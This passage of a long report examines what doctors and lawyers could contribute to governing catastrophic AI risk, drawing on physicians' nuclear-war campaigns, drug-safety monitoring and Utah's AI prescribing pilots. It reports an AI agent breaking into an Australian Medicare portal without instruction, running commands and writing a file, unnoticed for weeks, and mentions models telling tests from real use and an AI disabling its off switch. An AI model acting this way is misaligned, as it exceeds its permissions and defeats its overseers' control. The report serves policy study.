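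Belfield's account of unions helps explain why their warnings get a mixed reception. Following the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, he describes unions as having two faces. They use their control over labour to raise their members' pay, and they also give workers a way to report problems instead of quitting. A teacher who says that an AI tutor gives children wrong answers is reporting a problem, but may also benefit from the union's power to raise pay. The teacher may also be the first to notice the errors.

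A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The interest matters more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone can compare an AI tutor's answers with a textbook, so a teacher's motives hardly matter. Few people can check a forecast that AI will escape human control, so listeners have to rely more on the speaker's judgement, and an undisclosed interest does more damage. Teachers and actors have no special knowledge of that risk, so their unions add political weight to a declaration about it but very little evidence.

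Fear of losing work is a less likely motive for some other supporters of the declaration. These include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, which agree on few other subjects. So the coalition is doing more than defending its members' wages. But its members may not share one view of the danger, since a church might sign to protect children and a union to protect jobs.

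Financial interests can also make people too relaxed about AI. Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded two companies, holds equity in both and is an inventor on four AI-related patents, as the article discloses. He and Thaker write that they do not want to slow beneficial AI. These interests do not refute that view, just as a teacher's job does not refute a teacher's warning. The motives of AI companies' employees are even harder to judge. Those who ask for a slower pace may be risking the value of their shares, but they may also expect rules that burden their rivals more. Claiming that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous can also advertise it. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology, which in practice exempts hardly any of the people who know most about it.

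How much a profession stands to gain depends on what it asks for. If a medical association wants a law that only doctors may use AI to make a diagnosis, its members stand to benefit, and critics can fairly recall how professions have used the state to keep out competitors. Those same members would gain almost nothing from independent tests of whether AI models can help someone make a virus. A profession that wants a hearing on catastrophic risk would do well to make these two kinds of request in separate documents.

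### How far the nuclear analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy usually point to the role of private companies in AI, the speed of progress, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of a consensus about AI's risks like the one that formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

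After 1945, governments agreed about what the bomb had done, but they soon deadlocked over how to control it. Even that limited agreement is missing for AI.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals might behave. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve an American advantage, so an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will probably fail too. Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the wartime bomb project, which is a reason not to postpone safety research in the hope that a leading AI company can keep its secrets. Because statesmen once seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, similar ideas for AI are easier to raise. Hatz notes that it is also useful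 to discover that a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI.

This is a good reply to people who reject the comparison because AI is not a bomb, though the way Hatz chose works for the review made this conclusion likely. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely or making recommendations for AI, so most of the researchers whose work remained had already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their advice would work. It also focuses on governments and institutions, with little on campaigns by doctors or lawyers.

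The reply means that those professions can use the same method but may reach a different conclusion. Doctors today could repeat the Boston doctors' count for an engineered virus or a long failure of hospital computers, and they might find that treatment would save many people. To do the same for loss of control over AI, they would first need AI specialists to write a scenario detailed enough to count from.

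## What have medical bodies done about catastrophic AI risk so far?

Some doctors have warned about catastrophic AI risk since at least 2023, but they have done so as individual authors or through a few campaign groups. Professional bodies have published a good deal about AI, nearly all of it on how doctors should use AI with patients and whether AI could replace doctors.

### The *BMJ Global Health* article

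In May 2023, the peer-reviewed journal *BMJ Global Health* published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*. Two of its five authors, the neurosurgeon Ruth Mitchell and the physician Carlos Umaña, belonged to IPPNW. Some of the harms the paper described had already affected patients. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) cites the paper's example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. The device read too high in people with darker skin, so they received too little treatment.

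Most of the article was about larger dangers. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* summarises three that arise from the misuse of AI and from governments' failure to regulate it. The fourth would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could improve itself. The table's last column gives an assessment of how much medical training helps with each.

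| Threat | How it would harm people | What doctors can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and surveillance | AI sorts personal data and makes convincing fakes, which helps rulers to oppress people and can lead to conflict | The injuries from a conflict, but not whether AI caused it |
| Autonomous weapons | Cheap drones find and kill people without supervision | The injuries, but not how far the weapons would spread |
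| Unemployment | Tens to hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs within a decade | The effect of unemployment on health, but not the number of jobs |
| Self-improving AGI | Machines more capable than people harm or subjugate them | Very little until someone describes what the machines do |

Doctors have the most to add on unemployment, because they have long studied how losing work affects people's health. But losing a job is far less severe than a catastrophe that kills millions, and the forecast of job losses came from outside medicine.

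Mitchell and her co-authors argued that people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines far more intelligent than themselves. Such machines might use that intelligence to harm people, deliberately or not, and would have the means if someone connected them to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons. They concluded that this possibility "is real and has to be considered". The argument requires no medical knowledge and includes no estimate of how likely the harm is. A reader who thinks the chance is one in a million could accept the argument and still see no reason to stop AI research.

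BMJ Group's headline announced a call to halt "AI R&D", but in the passage that the technology journalist Trevor Mogg quoted, the article called for a moratorium only on "the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence", until governments had effective regulation in place. Medicine has a similar rule for drugs, which companies cannot sell until they have tested them.

The difference affects how well the proposal withstands the usual objection that a halt would lead to deaths. The inventor Ray Kurzweil raised this objection the same week, in response to a separate open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI. He pointed to "tremendous benefits" in medicine, education and energy, according to the American news site Common Dreams. A ban on all AI research would give up those benefits, but a ban on self-improving AGI would not have affected most medical AI in 2023. The line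 is harder to draw now because AI companies are using general-purpose models to speed up their own research, and doctors use such models too. Anyone who revived the proposal would have to say when a model that helps to design its successor counts as improving itself.

### Later articles

Richard Armitage, a British GP, warned other family doctors about AGI in his BJGP Life article *artificial general intelligence a risk to human health and humanity*. He divided the danger into misuse, in which terrorists or governments deploy AGI to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system acts against its makers' intentions. Under misuse, he described cyberattacks that alter patients' records or interfere with the equipment that monitors them. A hospital doctor could work out the consequences, such as which patients would get the wrong dose and how soon staff would notice. Armitage's claim that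 so vast an intelligence "would almost certainly disable its own 'off switch'" is weaker, because AI researchers disagree about it and a GP has no better way of settling it than anyone else.

In August 2025 the *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted an issue to human extinction. The American Medical Association (AMA) owns the journal, but the editors are independent, so the issue was not AMA policy. The issue included some distrust of parts of the research on existential risk. Critics often say that this research can give people who may never be born as much weight as people alive today. Doctors have a particular reason to be wary of this, since their ethics put the patient in front of them first. But the criticism does not apply to warnings of a catastrophe in the next ten years, which would kill patients whom doctors are treating now.

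An October 2026 study in *The Lancet* examined both nuclear war and AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the view that the likelihood of both "remains low" but the harm would be apocalyptic. The headline AI threat was malicious use, not loss of control. Malicious use includes engineered diseases, which doctors are much better placed to assess than loss of control.

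### Physicians for AI Safety

Armitage and two colleagues launched Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. It is a professional campaign group, like Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in 1961, and it began with a one-sentence statement that calls preventing severe harm from AI "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". Physicians, residents and medical students in any country may sign it. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) reprints a letter in which Armitage asks another doctor to sign.

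Armitage explains in the letter that the statement is short so that doctors can sign it without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. He hopes a long list of names will show how many doctors regard advanced AI as a public health danger and make it easier for their colleagues to speak up. He adds that the statement is not against all AI, and that many signatories use it in their work "to great benefit".

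The wording closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many technology leaders signed in 2023. That statement was also short, because its organisers had found that people hesitated to voice concern about the most severe risks. The doctors made an important change by referring to "severe harm" instead of "the risk of extinction from AI". More doctors can sign the new version, but a signature is less informative about which risks the signer is worried about. A psychiatrist worried about chatbots and suicide could sign it, as could an infectious disease specialist worried about engineered viruses, without believing that people might lose control of AI.

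IPPNW made a similar choice in 1980 when it declined to take positions on particular government policies. That restraint worked partly because the doctors gave a detailed account of what a bomb would do to a city. If a statement offers neither a policy nor an account of the injuries, its influence depends on who signs it and how many people sign. Armitage's letter gives no total and names one signatory, Ira Helfand, the emergency physician who estimated how many people might starve after a war between India and Pakistan. He is a good choice for reaching doctors who remember the nuclear campaigns, but his expertise is in the consequences of nuclear war, not AI.

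### The Australian incident

Armitage linked the timing of the letter to the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's announcement on 24 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

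| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one agency, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tip-offs from the public |
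| 11 September | Government staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

It therefore took OpenAI up to 54 days to identify the breach and 83 days to report it. Albanese called this "way too long", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

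The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The portal held statistics on subjects such as health spending, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he compared the break-in to climbing a fence, though not a very high one. But he was worried that the agent had broken in without being told to.

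Armitage's summary of the facts is mostly accurate. He wrote that the agent had bypassed access controls, taken non-public files and written files to the server, and that its developer noticed only weeks later, though OpenAI mentioned only one written file. He concluded that "health infrastructure" was within reach of AI systems that their developers cannot reliably control. The incident does not support so broad a claim, because it involved a website of spending figures rather than a hospital, and an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. However, an agent that can run instructions on a badly protected statistics server might do the same on a badly protected hospital server, where a changed file could injure someone.

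The incident is good evidence that an AI agent can act against its developer's intentions outside the laboratory, and that the developer may not notice for weeks. It is not medical evidence, because nobody in Australia had an injury for a doctor to examine, whereas the St Louis families who sent in their children's teeth gave scientists something to measure in the body. OpenAI's staff found the breach and government security staff confirmed it. Doctors could have described what a similar breach would do to a ward full of patients, as Armitage had begun to do in his earlier article.

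### IPPNW and nuclear command

IPPNW has concentrated on how AI could make nuclear war more likely. In January 2025 it held a webinar on the subject with ICAN and Pugwash. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. That October, at its world congress in Nagasaki, it set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat.

IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of the systems that command and control their nuclear weapons. One main reason is that equipment has produced false alarms in the past, and people prevented disaster by disregarding procedure or not completing an order. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. IPPNW also argues that machine learning speeds up warfare, which would leave leaders even less time to decide whether to launch.

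IPPNW also says that the world has survived because of luck. That is a poor reason to remove people from the decision, even though it seems to weaken the case for relying on human judgement, since a different officer might have believed the satellite. Petrov could doubt his equipment because he had other reasons to think an attack unlikely, and nobody can know in advance whether an AI system would also treat a warning as doubtful in a situation unlike any in its training data.

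The second argument raises a problem that a rule about human control may not solve. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have only minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system. IPPNW's demand covers this, because it would exclude AI from command and control altogether. Governments might find a full exclusion harder to accept than a promise to leave the final decision to a person. They might also find it harder to check, since an inspector cannot see from outside whether a warning system uses machine learning.

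In July 2026, IPPNW took these demands to a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican, where it asked for a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that the assembly urged world leaders to halt the arms races in both technologies.

This is the most established medical campaign on any part of catastrophic AI risk. It suits IPPNW because the doctors already know what a nuclear war would do, so they do not have to persuade anyone that it would be terrible. They rely on others to explain how command systems work and how AI would change them. The campaign also does not address most catastrophic AI risks. A treaty that kept AI away from nuclear weapons would do nothing about an engineered virus or an AI system that escaped human control by some other route.

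### What the official bodies say

The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist doctors. Its policy is that oversight of health care AI should depend on the risk of harm and benefit, taking into account how automated a system is, what it is for and how good the evidence is. Those criteria would also make sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but the policy applies them only to AI in health care.

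The association's more recent work is similar. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care. The AMA has also proposed who should be liable when clinical AI fails. Its warnings about chatbots go a little further, because people use chatbots outside clinics. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots* lists emotional dependency, misinformation and poor responses to people in crisis among the AMA's concerns, which are serious but involve harm to one person at a time. The AMA asked lawmakers to require continuous safety monitoring and reports of adverse events.

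The American College of Physicians published an ethics paper the same month. *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) lists the paper's three principles as rationality, self-governance and competence, all for AI in medical practice. The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, has a statement condemning nuclear weapons, but its statement on AI, first adopted in 2019, is about medical care.

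Six of the largest US physician organisations, including the AMA and the College, issued a joint statement on AI at the end of September 2026. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that they were responding to the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had said the day before that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The groups replied that such claims diminish doctors' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. Read alone, the statement's closing words, "We need to move carefully, and we need to get this right", could be mistaken for a warning about catastrophe.

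Deaton, in a post on Blog for Iowa, conflates this statement with the one from Physicians for AI Safety. He says the campaigners organised in response to Kennedy, but Armitage's letter cites the Australian announcement, which came five days before Kennedy spoke. He also says they made their statement "with six prominent physician organizations". The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the six organisations that issued it, and Physicians for AI Safety is not one of them. The mistake matters because an endorsement by the AMA and the College would have been the most important action any medical body had taken on catastrophic AI risk.

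The official bodies have understandably concentrated on clinical work. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the proportion in 2023. That September *JAMA* had published a paper which concluded that AI alone would probably do better than doctors at the purely cognitive parts of medicine. Members have an obvious stake in that question and want their associations to answer it. An association can work on catastrophic risk as well, but the subject has to compete with problems that its members face every day.

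### Compared with 1962 and 1982

| | 1962 | 1982 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | PSR, a year old | PSR, IPPNW and national groups such as MCANW | Physicians for AI Safety, a few months old; IPPNW on nuclear command |
| Medical evidence | A detailed count of the dead, the injured, doctors and hospital beds in one city | The same, with Hiroshima, burns cases and a government study of Detroit | General arguments, and one breach that injured nobody |
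| Official US bodies | Helping the government to plan civil defence | AMA and American College of Physicians had taken positions on nuclear war | Policies on AI in health care |

Doctors are about as organised on AI risk as they were on nuclear war in 1962, with a small new campaign group and a handful of articles in respected journals, but their evidence is weaker. The founders of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) spent months working out what a nuclear attack would do to Boston before they asked other doctors to act, so sceptical colleagues could check their figures. Physicians for AI Safety began by asking doctors to sign a one-sentence statement. This may bring in members faster, but the statement gives doctors who doubt the danger little reason to change their minds.

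The official bodies' silence is less surprising given that the AMA took more than 19 years after the Boston articles to resolve that it should inform the public about nuclear war. Only three and a half years have passed since the article in *BMJ Global Health*. But the Boston calculation was still valid when the AMA acted, whereas AI is changing quickly. The AI systems of 2023 could not have broken into the Medicare portal on their own initiative. If an association waits 19 years to respond to AI, it will be responding to a technology that nobody can now describe.

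When the American College of Physicians wrote its 1982 paper on nuclear war, it could draw on work that campaigners had already published. A committee writing a similar paper on AI today would find several warnings by doctors but would have to do most of the medical calculations itself.

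## What could health professions contribute on AI?

A medical committee writing about catastrophic AI risk could draw on methods already used in health care. Hospitals plan for pandemics, drug regulators look for rare side effects, and clinical researchers know how to stop a trial that is hurting people. Some of these methods would transfer to AI much better than others.

### Counting beds in a pandemic

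The US government's 2005 pandemic influenza plan gave figures for a national version of the Boston calculation. In both of its scenarios, 90 million Americans fall ill. The number who need a hospital bed is 865,000 in the moderate scenario, based on the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and 9.9 million in the severe one, based on 1918. About 15% of hospital patients in each scenario need intensive care.

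American hospitals have roughly 900,000 staffed beds, and patients normally fill about three-quarters of them, leaving about 225,000 free. Fewer than 100,000 beds are for intensive care, and perhaps 30,000 of these are free on an ordinary day. The average number of beds an epidemic fills is the number of patients times the length of stay, divided by the length of the epidemic. The table assumes a stay of seven days, or ten in intensive care.

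| Average beds needed at once | Moderate | Severe | Normally free |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beds, eight-week epidemic | 108,000 | 1,240,000 | 225,000 |
| All beds, one-year epidemic | 17,000 | 190,000 | 225,000 |
| Intensive care, eight-week epidemic | 23,000 | 265,000 | 30,000 |
| Intensive care, one-year epidemic | 3,500 | 41,000 | 30,000 |

Hospitals could probably get through the moderate pandemic. The severe one, if it lasted eight weeks, would require more beds than the country has. Slowing it to a year would leave enough ordinary beds but too few intensive care beds, unless hospitals converted other rooms, as many did for COVID-19. These estimates are averages, so demand would be higher at the peak, and some nurses would be ill too.

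A deliberate release could be worse than these figures suggest. In the spring of 2020, nurses from other states went to help in New York because the virus had not yet hit their own hospitals as hard. If someone released a disease in several cities at once, fewer places could spare staff. Doctors could publish a second count for that case. They would need estimates of how fast the disease spread and how ill it made people, but not a description of the organism. The count therefore would not help anyone make the organism.

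The connection to AI is still the weak point, because counting hospital beds cannot establish that AI makes such an attack more likely. A critic could accept every figure in the table and conclude only that the government should buy ventilators.

### Reporting rare harms

In August 1998 US regulators licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 doctors and others had sent 15 reports of the condition to the national reporting system for vaccines, and health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at around one in 10,000.

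Trials miss harms like this because they include too few people. If researchers see no case of a harm among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a trial of 3,000 people can't rule out a harm that affects one in 1,000. Once a million people take the drug, a harm that affects one in 10,000 will hurt about 100 of them, and somebody may notice.

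Most doctors who notice an adverse drug reaction do not report it. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir found that a typical reporting system missed 94% of reactions. Regulators therefore compare proportions of reports. If 10 of the 200 reports about one drug mention liver failure (5%), but only 1% of the reports about all other drugs do, the ratio is 5. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal of a possible adverse reaction if there are three or more reports and the result passes a statistical test.

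A signal is a reason to investigate and is often false. News coverage prompts people to report a reaction they would otherwise have ignored. A drug for patients with weak hearts will collect reports of heart attacks whether or not it causes them. Regulators usually cannot work out from reports alone how often a harm occurs, because the reports don't include the people who took the drug and were fine.

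A similar system for AI would need to record:

- the model and version, with the tools and permissions it had
- the task someone had given it
- what it did, and what stopped it
- the harm, or the harm that nearly followed
- the dates when someone noticed and when they reported it
- how many similar tasks the model carried out in the same period

AI regulators could do better than drug regulators on the last item. AI companies can log what their agents do, so they could report the number of uneventful runs as well as the bad ones. At present, even medical AI has no standard system for reporting near misses and adverse events. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists this among the gaps in regulation.

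Lawmakers have begun to require reports about the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if deaths or serious injuries are imminent |
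| EU code of practice, 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, major security breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| US drug rules, for comparison | Serious reactions that the drug's label does not mention | 15 days |

California's reporting deadlines resemble those for drugs, but its threshold for reporting is much higher. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so it would probably not have met that threshold. Drug regulators want reports of suspicious rashes as well as deaths, because milder reactions may appear first. California lets the public send in reports, but the public rarely sees what happens inside an AI company.

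Doctors who have run systems for reporting drug side effects could help to lower that threshold and to sort real signals from false ones. But this method finds harms that happen repeatedly, and people might not recover from a first loss of control over AI. The only way to address this is to collect reports of near misses, which helps only if the disaster can also happen in a smaller form that someone survives. The method may also be too slow. Health officials took ten months to detect the vaccine's harm, and an AI company may replace a model in less time than that.

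### Trials and the power to stop them

New drugs reach people in stages. A phase 1 trial gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. A phase 2 trial includes up to several hundred patients. A phase 3 trial usually includes 300 to 3,000 and has a comparison group. The regulator waits for these trials before deciding whether the company may sell the drug, and monitoring continues afterwards.

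In many large drug trials, an independent monitoring board knows which patients are getting the drug, but the company and the doctors do not. The board's members should have no financial stake in the result. In December 2006 the board for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug made by Pfizer, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial of about 15,000 people and abandoned the drug, after spending about $800 million on it.

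Boards follow rules that researchers write before the trial starts. A board that checks for a benefit five times, and accepts the usual 5% chance of error each time, has about a 14% chance of finding one that does not exist. Many trials therefore stop early for success only if the chance of error is below 0.1%. Boards generally need less evidence to stop a trial when the drug seems to be doing harm.

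An AI company could give an independent board its internal test results and incident logs, and a contractual right to halt work. One rule might be that agents lose internet access after any unauthorised break-in until the board finds the cause. The rule would have to be written beforehand, since a company racing its competitors will always have reasons to carry on. Doctors and statisticians who have sat on clinical trial boards know how to draft such rules and how companies try to get round them.

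The comparison with drug trials fails in several ways. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas a drug works the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Patients in a trial have also agreed to take part, and a drug in the laboratory can harm few people outside it, but an AI agent can harm outsiders before its release. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so a test before public release would have come too late. Patients also respond to a drug more or less independently, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a thousand good runs are little protection against a situation that makes all the copies fail together.

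The hardest difference is that a board can't compare the number of catastrophes in two groups and stop when one group has more. It would have to watch for something that seems to predict catastrophe, such as attempts to avoid monitoring. Such substitutes have misled medical researchers. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol as Pfizer had hoped, but they died at a higher rate than patients who didn't take it.

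### The dispute in Utah

Control over who may practise is the one formal power on this list that medicine already has. Utah tested it in 2026.

Utah's AI office can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can try products the rules would otherwise forbid. Under a twelve-month agreement with the office, the company Doctronic used an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The chatbot could not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In the first phase, a doctor approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In later phases, the chatbot would send renewals itself, and doctors would review them soon afterwards and eventually check only a sample.

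Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from news reports of its January launch (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a request signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

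The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because doctors were reviewing every renewal. They said medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and reminded the board that it served "in an advisory capacity". Smith summarized their reply to the board as "no, you don't have a say in it".

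Many American medical boards can revoke licences themselves, but in Utah that power belongs to the Division of Professional Licensing, which the state medical board advises. The division was a party to the Doctronic agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no pilot can go ahead unless the agency that regulates the field approves it. So the division could have blocked the chatbot but chose not to. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record Smith asking whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group.

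Other groups came to the board's support. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to it a week later, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. On 30 July eleven organisations, among them Public Citizen (2026) and Physicians for a National Health Program, wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association. They wanted it to push boards to oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their safety and legality. They also proposed five principles:

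1. A licensed clinician who has looked at the patient's circumstances remains accountable for each decision.
2. Boards require evidence of when doctors override the AI, and do not assume that a named supervisor is supervising.
3. Patients know when AI is involved and how much a doctor has reviewed.
4. Companies keep records that investigators can use.
5. Boards work with federal regulators where the software may count as a medical device.

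The Federation could advise boards but not give them orders, and its guidance did not cover the case. Its staff had told the Utah board in June that the guidance was for AI tools that assist a doctor, not AI that acts alone.

The board did not get its suspension, but a new working group gives it regular meetings with the AI office and a chance to comment on new proposals. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and tightened the test for moving to the second phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) puts the number of medicines at 190, so doctors might have checked only one or two renewals of each. Doctronic now needs 250 renewals within each group of medicines before that group can advance. The office does not say who asked for this, though it acknowledges that the board raised concerns about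 supervision.

Even the new test is weak by the standards of drug safety. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. Early results were encouraging. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from Utah's AI office, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. But agreement does not measure harm, since two doctors can miss the same drug interaction.

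In September the state went further and let Nolla Health begin a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves each prescription, and a second stage of 500, in which doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards. The AI office relaxes supervision in such pilots only after the AI agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time. Under the pilots' stopping rule, a company must report any severe reaction within 24 hours, and the AI then automatically returns to full human review. Most reporting deadlines for frontier AI are far longer.

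The doctors had an interest in the outcome, because renewals bring patients to their offices. Nolla's chief executive wants AI to help people who would otherwise go without care, and ASCO AI in Oncology reports that about one in three Americans live where health care is scarce. The board's claim is at least easy to check, by counting the interactions that the AI and the doctors each miss. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania criticised Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He wants AI to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence, but he does not oppose AI prescribing.

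The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, so the Food and Drug Administration could still decide that these systems are medical devices. Every prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence. If the AI makes a mistake, that doctor may face a complaint, although Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not yet settled how much responsibility the company bears.

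Legislators can also change what AI is allowed to do in medicine. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and members of Congress have introduced a bill that could let federally approved AI prescribe drugs. In March a doctor asked a section of the American Medical Association to draft model laws against AI prescribing and against independent licences for AI (Tyroch, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*). The association has since announced a policy against licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

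None of this applies to the companies that train the most advanced models, because training a model is not the practice of medicine. Hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that do not keep records or report incidents. But health care is only one market for general-purpose AI, and a developer could decide to do without it.

### American and Chinese doctors

In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. IPPNW's American and Soviet founders showed in the 1980s that doctors from rival countries could work together. The new channel gives doctors something specific to offer.

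Officials on both sides will have to decide which incidents are worth reporting. For outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, provide a test. Officials who learn of an unusual event ask whether its effect on health is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

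The questions would need only small changes for AI. The break-in at the Medicare portal did little damage, so the answer to the first question would be no. But it would have qualified on the second and third, because it was unexpected and an American company's agent had entered an Australian system. This threshold is more useful than one that requires an injury.

A rule like this works only if people are free to say what they have seen. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. He died of it the next month. A reprimand like Li's might well deter a Chinese doctor from reporting an AI failure that embarrassed the government or a leading company. Soviet doctors were not free either, but they talked mainly about the effects of American and Soviet bombs, which their government was happy for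 them to discuss.

American doctors also face obstacles. Their government has left the WHO, where they used to meet Chinese colleagues regularly. Both countries restrict the transfer of health data, so doctors could compare methods and totals but not patients' records. Leading Chinese and Western AI scientists have already been meeting since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they are better placed than doctors to discuss how to test a model or check that an agreement is being kept.

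American and Chinese doctors could jointly estimate what the same engineered outbreak would do to Chicago and to Wuhan, including how many hospital beds it would require. Each government would then have an estimate that its own doctors had helped produce. The estimate would not depend on any forecast about self-improving AI or require either side to reveal what its models can do. Getting it to national leaders would be harder without someone like Yevgeny Chazov, a doctor who treated the Soviet leaders.

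## What could lawyers contribute on AI?

When an AI system injures a patient, a lawyer can sue the company that built it, and a judge can order the company to pay or to stop. Lawyers also draft the rules that companies must follow and advise governments on what existing treaties require of them.

Drafting matters because some of AI companies' promises can't be enforced. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for companies to look for risks during training and after release, and to have outsiders check their systems. But according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the accord sets no compulsory deadline and no penalty. A lawyer would add a deadline, a penalty for missing it, and a rule about who chooses the outside checker.

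Interpreting an existing treaty can sometimes make a new one unnecessary. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Lawyers could argue that a government breaks this rule if it knows an AI model can help people make such weapons and still lets a company release it. The government would at least have to respond, though it could reasonably say that the treaty doesn't mention software.

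### Four steps to a negligence claim

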